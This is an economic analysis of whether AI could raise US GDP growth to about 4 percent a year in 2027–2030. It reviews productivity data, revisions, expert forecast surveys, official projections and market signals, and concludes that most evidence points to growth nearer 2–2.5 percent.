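Moll and Imas say that annual growth of 4–5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than double-digit growth, although they don't offer it as a forecast. They suggest starting from how much richer the country might be in 15 years and working back to a growth rate. Doubling output by 2041 sounds like a lot but requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent.

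Even the doubling would probably leave growth below 4 percent this decade, because growth would rise gradually. If it rose by the same amount every year from 2 percent in 2026, and output doubled by 2041, growth would reach about 7 percent in the final year but average a little under 3 percent from 2027 to 2030.

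## What the productivity figures show so far

If AI is already speeding up growth, the first sign should be faster growth in output per hour. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm business grew at an annualised 4.9 percent. It would have to grow at about that pace for four years to bring GDP growth to 4 percent. But over the whole year it grew by 2.4 percent, less than in 2024, when people used AI less at work.

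### Productivity since 2019

BLS first put third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent. Economists expected it to raise that to 4.5 percent after BEA's upgrade to GDP, according to Reuters, so even the revised figure was a surprise. The table combines it with earlier figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in November:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, nonfarm business (percent a year) |
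|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Needed for 4 percent GDP growth | 4.6–4.8 |

Goldman Sachs' five-year average shows a slightly smaller improvement. On either measure, productivity growth has recovered from a poor decade to near its long-run average, but it would have to double to reach the rate in the last row.

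The recovery has largely excluded manufacturing, where output per hour fell at an annualised rate of 0.5 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). Manufacturing output per hour is less than 1 percent above its 2017 level.

### Better equipment or better methods

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits growth in output per hour in private nonfarm business into its three parts:

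| Percentage points a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labour quality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP growth | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Total factor productivity accounts for more than half of the improvement since 2019, but its growth nearly halved in 2025. The 2025 figure is preliminary and could rise a little, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since raised its estimate of that year's output.

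Servers added little to capital deepening up to 2024, the latest year with detailed figures. Computers and other information-processing equipment contributed 0.1 percentage point that year, compared with 0.5 point a year in the 1990s. Research and software together contributed 0.7 point. Some of that was AI companies' own work, but the category covers every drug company and software firm in the country. The equipment figure should be higher for 2025 and 2026, when spending on data centres was much larger.

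TFP also rises when people work harder. If a busy café's staff serve 110 customers an hour instead of 100, the statistics show a 10 percent gain in efficiency, even if their methods haven't changed. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version of TFP that subtracts an estimate of how hard firms are working their staff and machines. This adjusted series comes closest to measuring technical progress, and it has been weak. In *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, Poleg charts the series' five-year average up to mid-2026 and finds no sustained acceleration since AI arrived. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites growth of just 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025. Frey calls this labour productivity, but the series he cites appears to be TFP, so it also leaves out the gain from extra equipment.

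The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth, using a model in which long fast and slow periods alternate. At the end of 2025 the probability was 57 percent based on labour productivity but 21 percent based on adjusted TFP.

The same split appeared at the start of the computer boom. Labour productivity began to pull away from TFP in about mid-1996, and when the researchers gave their model data only up to 1997, labour productivity again gave the more optimistic signal. They take this as a reason for "cautious optimism". But it is only one precedent, and an investment boom that brought no lasting productivity gains could have looked much the same at this stage. Even a repeat of the computer boom would fall well short of the productivity growth needed for 4 percent GDP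 growth, since output per hour grew only about 3 percent a year at the boom's height.

### Looking for AI's effect

The recent run of good productivity growth began in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. But growth over four quarters peaked at 3.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024, just before firms' adoption of AI sped up. It has been between 2.3 and 2.8 percent since the start of 2025, while use of AI at work has grown by about half. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has older causes, though they expect large effects eventually.

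The timing of recent productivity growth doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because other sources of growth may have faded as AI's contribution grew. Workers' estimates of the time they save imply that AI has added up to 0.4 percentage point a year since late 2024, and data centres may have added about 0.3 point in 2025. Together these would account for most of the difference between recent growth and the 1.5 percent rate of 2007–19. If so, other sources of growth can't have improved much since the 2010s, though something other than AI must explain why growth was so strong in 2024.

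A better test is to compare industries. If AI is the cause, productivity should have sped up most in the industries that use it most, and only after they started using it. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) look for its effect in industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries produce with fewer inputs. The results are less robust when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread. The main model also links AI to a shift towards younger and less educated workers, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI.

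Goldman Sachs finds that technology, scientific research, engineering and consulting contributed most of the speed-up in productivity growth since the pandemic, or 0.3 to 0.4 percentage point. These industries have some of the best uses for AI, and Goldman Sachs thinks the tech sector's strength is at least partly due to AI. But nearly half of the five years it studied came before ChatGPT's release.

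Some of the strongest recent productivity gains came in work where generative AI is less common. Output per hour grew by 4.4 percent in wholesale trade and 2.9 percent in retail in 2025, according to BLS. Distribution is among the business functions least likely to use AI, though a wholesaler can use it in sales or accounting.

Surveys of managers lean towards a positive effect. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, report that American executives already see gains from AI and expect larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The measured gains are smaller than those the executives perceive. They seem to come mostly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting, so studies that look only for job cuts would miss much of the effect.

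### Other explanations

Several other things changed after 2019. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, an economist at Oxford Economics listed strong investment, more new businesses, faster adoption of technology and lasting remote work among the factors behind productivity, according to RTTNews. New businesses are a plausible explanation for growth in 2023 and 2024, because they can start with modern methods instead of converting old ones and may take years to grow large enough to affect the national figures. Remote work is a less plausible explanation, because if it makes people more productive, most of the gain should have come when they started working from home in 2020 and 2021.

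Changes in the mix of workers had a large but brief effect on productivity growth. Labour quality rose by 2.8 percent in 2020, when less skilled workers were more likely to lose their jobs, and fell by 0.8 percent in 2021 as they returned to work. Since 2019 it has contributed an average of 0.3 point a year, the same as before the pandemic, so it explains none of the speed-up.

Firms may also have hired too many people after the pandemic and then increased output without adding many more. Suppose a company ends 2022 with 3 percent more employees than it needs. If it meets rising demand without hiring for three years, its productivity grows about 1 percentage point a year faster than its methods improve. After that the extra growth stops. Overhiring would explain why hiring was so weak while output grew, and why productivity growth was highest in 2024. It explains technology companies less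 well by late 2025. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who accepts that overhiring probably caused the first job cuts. But the cuts continued while the industry was booming, so Brown infers that AI is making a large contribution.

### The argument over a take-off

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University made the best-known case that productivity was taking off. New data had lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but the economy had kept growing, and he estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent. He argued that firms were leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase". He also described a small group of firms that use AI agents to do weeks of work in hours.

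Later data have weakened this case. When Brynjolfsson wrote, GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 was tracking at 3.7 percent, but BEA now puts it at 0.2 percent. BLS puts productivity growth for the year at 2.3 percent. That is still higher than the 1.9 percent other analysts had estimated, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a new trend. The Decoder points out that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, which gives him a financial interest in AI adoption.

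He has also bet that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Based on the nonfarm business figures, he would now win even if growth fell to about 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade. The bet was bold after the slow 2010s, but winning it would be weak evidence that GDP can grow by 4 percent.

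In February, Torsten Slok of Apollo, who credits AI investment with a large part of recent GDP growth, saw no sign of AI in productivity, employment or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. Klein (2026) made a similar point in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* in August, when the data showed output per hour rising by about 2 percent, only slightly faster than from 2004 to 2019. Frey argues that AI won't match even the computer boom, because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided.

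The sceptics are right about the data so far, but their evidence is a much weaker guide to 2029. The national productivity figures would also have looked unremarkable in 1995, just before productivity growth picked up.

### How many quarters it takes to see a new trend

Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, a speech by the president of the San Francisco Fed, urges policymakers to look for early signs of AI's effects. Quarterly productivity figures are a poor place to find them. In the 11 quarters from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, annualised growth ranged from −0.1 to 4.9 percent. It averaged 2.6 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over more quarters reduces the noise:

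standard error of the average = standard deviation ÷ √(number of quarters)

Suppose we want to know whether the trend has risen from 2 to 3.5 percent. With eight quarters of data, the standard error of the average is 1.6 ÷ √8 = 0.57 point. If the trend were still 2 percent, the average would exceed 2.9 percent only one time in twenty (2 + 1.645 × 0.57 = 2.9), so a higher average would be fairly good evidence of a change. If the trend were 3.5 percent, the average would exceed 2.9 percent 84 percent of the time.

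The next table repeats the calculation for other periods. These 11 quarters included no recession, so the last column uses a larger standard deviation:

| Quarters of data | Chance of detecting a 3.5 percent trend, standard deviation 1.6 (percent) | Same, standard deviation 2.5 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | 33 |
| 8 | 84 | 52 |
| 12 | 95 | 67 |
| 16 | 98 | 77 |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the trend, we would need about two years of data in calm conditions and four and a half years in rougher ones. If the trend rose at the start of 2027, we might not know until 2029, or even 2031. The calculation assumes that each quarter is independent of the last and that nobody revises the data.

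By the same test, the average of 2.6 percent since the start of 2024 is too low to rule out a 2 percent trend. It is somewhat better evidence against a 3.5 percent trend, which would produce an average this low only about one time in thirty.

A trend of 4.8 percent, high enough for 4 percent GDP growth, would stand out much sooner, after two to five quarters. But anyone who checks the data every quarter will get false alarms. Growth averaged more than 4 percent in the second and third quarters of 2025, enough to pass the test for two quarters, but then averaged 1.6 percent over the next three.

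### Revisions and missing workers

Revisions to productivity figures can be as large as the changes people are looking for. BLS initially estimated productivity growth of 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026, cut the estimate to 0.3 percent in June, and had raised it to 1.4 percent by November.

Errors in hours worked matter as much as errors in output. In March 2026, BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, mainly because it had lowered its figures for hours in 2024 and 2025. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains how such a revision could be wrong. Employers often include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give BLS, but not in their state unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. BLS uses the insurance records to correct its headcounts, so it may remove people who are still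 working and overstate productivity as a result.

The revision lowered job growth in 2025 by 403,000 jobs, or about 0.25 percent of employment. If all of those jobs were real, the official figure overstates productivity growth through 2025 by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is a rough upper limit. Part of the apparent take-off would then be a counting error.

Another check is to measure output from incomes instead of spending. BLS does this for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP. Until this autumn, these figures showed productivity growing 2.9 percent in 2025, which looked like good evidence for a boom. After BEA's annual revision in September, BLS cut that to 2.1 percent and raised its main nonfarm figure from 2.1 to 2.3 percent, so the two now roughly agree.

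### AI output that the statistics miss

Statisticians also have to separate price increases from improvements in quality. Suppose an office software subscription rises from $100 to $120 because it now includes an AI assistant. Real output rises by 20 percent if statisticians value the assistant at $20, but doesn't change if they treat the whole increase as inflation. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features, so this problem may already be affecting the data. Such choices can matter a lot, as when BEA's revision of third-quarter software prices raised both GDP growth and measured productivity growth.

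When statisticians undercount the AI that firms use in their ordinary work, the errors mostly cancel out in national totals. If they understate how much AI a bank buys, they understate the AI company's output but overstate the bank's value added by the same amount. Undercounting matters only for AI that counts directly in GDP, such as a consumer's subscription or an export.

GDP also leaves out most of the value people get from free or cheap chatbots. If 120 million Americans each got $50 a month in value from AI beyond what they paid, the uncounted total would be $72 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. Counting it would add about 0.06 percentage point a year to growth if the gain were spread over four years.

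## What forecasters expect

Productivity data may not show a new trend until 2029 or later, so estimates of growth before then must come from forecasts. Most forecasters expect GDP to grow by 2 to 2.5 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Economists expect growth to average 3.3 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 if AI comes to outperform people at most tasks. That average includes two years of ordinary growth that are almost over, so growth in the remaining years would be closer to 4 percent.

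### The Chicago Fed survey

The most detailed forecasts come from a survey the Chicago Fed published in March 2026. Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or research institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited finished it, and about a third of the economists were based in North America. Reweighting the economists' answers to match the people invited made little difference.

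Respondents gave one forecast based on everything they believed, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030:

| AI progress | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability (percent) | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–29 (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 39 | 2.0 |
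| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driverless taxis go anywhere a person can drive | 47 | 2.6 |
| Rapid | Outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents; robots can help in any home or factory | 14 | 3.3 |

AI counts as having an ability only if it can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI, so respondents had to judge that themselves. Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.5 percent, the same as the economists' median overall forecast.

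The other groups gave similar answers for this decade but differed more about the late 2040s:

| Median growth forecast (percent a year) | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

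The survey's best-known result is a median forecast, for economists and AI experts combined, of around 4 percent growth in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid. Their combined median for 2025–29 is 3.5 percent.

Economists who expected little change mostly pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of chips and power. Some respondents in the top fifth of growth forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030, with gains that would outweigh all of these obstacles.

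### What the forecasts imply for 2027 to 2029

Output grew by 2.1 percent in 2025 and will probably have grown by about 2.5 percent in 2026. For growth to average 3.3 percent over the five years to 2029, it would have to average 4.0 percent in the last three:

(5 × 3.3 − 2.1 − 2.5) ÷ 3 = 4.0

AI experts and superforecasters forecast average growth of 3.7 percent over the five years if AI progresses rapidly, which would require 4.6 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. Taken literally, all three groups' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would bring growth of 4 percent or more from 2027. The forecasters may not have meant that, since few people work out what a five-year average implies for its last three years. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent implies only 2.6 percent for 2027 to 2029.

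The median economist in the survey saw a one-in-ten chance that five-year growth would be below 1.0 percent and the same chance that it would be above 4.0 percent. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, the chance of at least 3.3 percent is about one in four.

Rapid AI progress accounts for less than a third of the one-in-four chance that growth reaches 3.3 percent. Economists put the probability of rapid progress at 14 percent and gave growth about an even chance of reaching 3.3 percent if it happened, which contributes 7 percentage points. The rest comes from ordinary uncertainty about the economy, including the possibility of a boom in 2026. That boom did not happen, so one in four is probably too high now.

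### Why experts disagree

Karger and colleagues split the spread in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7 |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 16.1 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9 |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3 |

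The last share is tiny because economists don't expect AI's abilities to make a big difference to growth this decade. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent, a gap of 13 percentage points. Their growth forecast is only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than in the other two scenarios, so that gap changes expected growth by about 0.13 point. But when they assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts range from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

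Cunningham had compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Both findings could be right, because his list includes a model that projects growth of 30 percent a year, and the survey may have included few people with such extreme expectations. The split also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so two economists who disagree about which of those is more likely appear to disagree about economics. Still, the main result seems sound for economists, who mostly doubt that the economy can absorb better AI quickly.

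### Updates since the survey

A second panel answered a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but had the same overall growth forecast of 2.5 percent. The median economist also saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 5.0 percent, up from 4.0 percent in the main survey. The panels contained different people, so these differences may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

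The panel also included computer scientists, who expected growth of 3.0 percent overall and 5.0 percent if AI progresses rapidly. They know more about AI than most economists do, but probably less about what limits GDP.

Forecasters surveyed in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 raised their average estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

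In April, the best AI model had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected the task length at that success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

The panel did not update its GDP forecasts that spring. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that in a later survey by the institute, roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. The answers suggest that few of them expect a dramatic change, but the question didn't mention GDP, and an economy growing at 4 percent might not look very different to most people.

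### Official and private forecasts

Organisations that publish regular forecasts are more cautious than the economists in the survey. Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection for 2027 is 2.4 percent, and none of them expects more than 2.9 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The Philadelphia Fed (2026) collects projections from professional forecasters, and the consultancy Deloitte (2026) publishes its own:

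| Forecaster | Date | Period | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | February 2026 | 2027–36 | 1.8 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | September 2026 | 2027 | 2.4 |
| Professional forecasters, Philadelphia Fed | May 2026 | 2027, 2028, 2029 | 1.9, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Goldman Sachs (potential output) | October 2025 | 2025–29 | 2.1 |
| Deloitte | Early 2026 | 2030 | About 1.7 |
| White House budget office | 2025 | 2025–29 | 2.8 |

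Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine such forecasts for 2025–29. Eight of them, including one from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The exception came from the White House, which has a political interest in predicting fast growth because such predictions make future deficits look smaller.

These forecasts allow for AI. CBO includes about 0.1 percentage point a year of extra TFP growth from it, and Goldman Sachs expects it to help raise potential growth to 2.3 percent in the early 2030s. Goldman Sachs says growth could be much faster if adoption speeds up or AI makes human input to knowledge work redundant, but it treats this as a risk and leaves it out of its main forecast. The professional forecasters raised their projection for 2029 from 1.9 to 2.3 percent between two surveys. That is a large change for a year so far ahead, but the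 new projection is still far below 4 percent.

In its newest outlook, the IMF treats AI mainly as a source of demand. It raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.0 to 3.1 percent because AI investment was offsetting the energy shock from war in the Middle East (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). The IMF also sees the AI boom as a risk (Associated Press, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

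American macroeconomists share that worry. In a survey dated 30 November 2026, they saw little danger of a recession soon, and their most common answer for when the next one would start was 2029 or later. They thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). A recession that began in 2029 would fall within the four years from 2027 to 2030 and could easily pull average growth below 4 percent, even if AI had greatly raised growth before then.

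### The people who predict about 4 percent

On 18 September 2026, Elon Musk wrote that "AI roughly doubles US GDP growth next year from ~2% to ~4%", and that the increase could be larger. He called this a guess and gave no reasons. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) notes that his figure is far above any mainstream forecast for 2027. Musk runs SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Tesla, which is developing robots and driverless cars, so he gains if investors expect a lot from AI.

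The timing is the least plausible part of Musk's prediction. Workers' estimates of the time they save imply that AI has been adding up to 0.4 percentage point a year to productivity growth. Data centres and rising share prices also add something to GDP growth, but AI's effect would have to jump within months for it to contribute 2 points in 2027. GDP could still grow by 4 percent that year if demand were strong enough.

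Jack Clark of Anthropic, which sells AI, has suggested that GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. EconoTimes reports that Clark said this depended on conditions resembling a singularity, meaning runaway technological progress, and called the prospect outlandish. The figure is almost the same as GDP in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, so it isn't independent support for that scenario.

The economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if the US avoids a recession, according to EconoTimes. In an outlook from spring 2026, he argues that AI has already raised the economy's potential output and that firms have only begun to catch up. He defines potential output more broadly than CBO does, as what the economy could produce if the average firm lagged behind the best ones by no more than it usually does.

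On this view, growth comes first from building data centres and from shareholders' spending, while workers using AI become more productive. Larger gains follow as firms reorganise, the best users of AI take business from their rivals, and lower costs reduce prices. Levanon has since added a second investment boom, in which companies build products that AI makes possible, such as AI tutors, robots and driverless lorries.

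A large gap between the best firms and the rest is weak evidence of how quickly the others will catch up, and Levanon himself thinks the gap could widen first. He also expects AI to ease inflation eventually, which would let the Federal Reserve keep interest rates lower, but so far the Fed has been raising them.

The middle of his forecast range is only 3.5 percent, and even that assumes no recession. Three years of 3.5 percent growth and one year of none would average 2.6 percent. The US has had four recessions since 1982, so another by 2030 would not be surprising. Moll and Imas, who consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, are looking 10 to 15 years ahead.

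### Prediction markets and interest rates

Prediction markets are the most direct source on what people expect when they have money at stake. Someone who buys a contract for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event happens presumably thinks the chance is above 10 percent. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some very important areas.

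Betting markets can help predict the next quarterly GDP figure. In October 2026 the economist Jeremy Horpedahl published a blend of forecasts that drew on Kalshi, a betting market. He expected BEA's first estimate for the third quarter to be 3.24 percent and its final one 3.15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Horpedahl Puts U.S. Third-Quarter 2026 GDP Growth Near 3.2%* (2026). The first estimate was close, at 3.4 percent, but the second was 4.3 percent.

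A market on average growth from 2027 to 2030 would be harder to interpret, because traders would have to tie up their money for four years. Suppose the true chance of 4 percent growth is 10 percent and the contract trades at 20 cents. Someone who bets against it puts up 80 cents and gets back 90 cents on average, a gain of 12.5 percent. Government bonds paying 4 percent a year would earn 17 percent over the same period without the risk. Unless the market paid interest on traders' money, the price could stay at 20 cents even if most traders knew the true chance was 10 percent.

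Long-term interest rates reflect the views of many more investors. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. Economists often write this as

real interest rate = impatience + a × expected growth in consumption per person

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and *a* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If *a* is 1, a rise of 2 percentage points in expected growth raises the real interest rate by 2 points. Low real rates on 30-year bonds would therefore be good evidence that investors don't expect decades of rapid growth.

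Long-term real interest rates are a much weaker guide to growth over the next four years than to growth over several decades. If investors expected growth of 4 percent instead of 2 from 2027 to 2030, followed by a return to normal, the average growth they expected over 30 years would rise by only 0.27 percentage point (4 × 2 ÷ 30). Over ten years, the average would rise by 0.8 point. Even that would be hard to detect in ten-year bond yields, because real rates also depend on government borrowing, the Fed's policy, foreign demand for American bonds and how much risk investors will accept.

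AI can also push interest rates up without raising growth, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers even if the data centres later prove unprofitable. And if people expect AI to threaten their jobs, they may save more, which would push rates down even if they expected the economy as a whole to boom. So the high US mortgage rates of late 2026 are consistent with optimism about AI, but inflation and the Fed's rate increases can explain much of the rise.

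### How reliable these forecasts are

Forecasters tend to start from past averages, which work well until the trend changes. Past averages would have given poor forecasts around the computer boom. According to BEA's annual figures, GDP grew by an average of 3.0 percent a year in the ten years to 1996. A forecast of the same rate for 1997 to 2000 would have been 1.5 points too low, because growth averaged 4.5 percent. By the end of 2000 the ten-year average had risen to about 3.4 percent, which would have been about 1.1 points too high for the next four years, when growth averaged 2.3 percent.

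Combining many forecasts doesn't solve this. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Weitz 2026) compares GDP forecasts from company finance chiefs with those from professional forecasters. The finance chiefs disagree with one another three times as much as the professionals do, yet the two groups' consensus forecasts match because individual errors cancel out. Shared errors don't cancel out, so if most forecasters rely on the same 20 years of slow growth, their agreement on 2 percent is less reassuring than it looks. Karger and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own survey, which displayed past growth rates prominently next to the questions.

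Economists may have underestimated adoption. Their median forecast was that workers would use generative AI in 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030. The share had reached 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026, and even if it grows only linearly, the trend in worker surveys would put it at about 12 percent by mid-2030.

Most of the long-range forecasts also predate the newest models. Goldman Sachs published its figures in October 2025, and the Chicago Fed survey and CBO's projections date from no later than February 2026. But better AI alone would not change the economists' forecasts much. If they now ruled out slow progress and thought moderate and rapid progress were equally likely, their own growth forecasts for each scenario would imply 2.95 percent a year for 2025–29, or about 3.4 percent for 2027–29. They would expect 4 percent only if they were certain of rapid progress or changed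 their minds about how quickly the economy can make use of AI.
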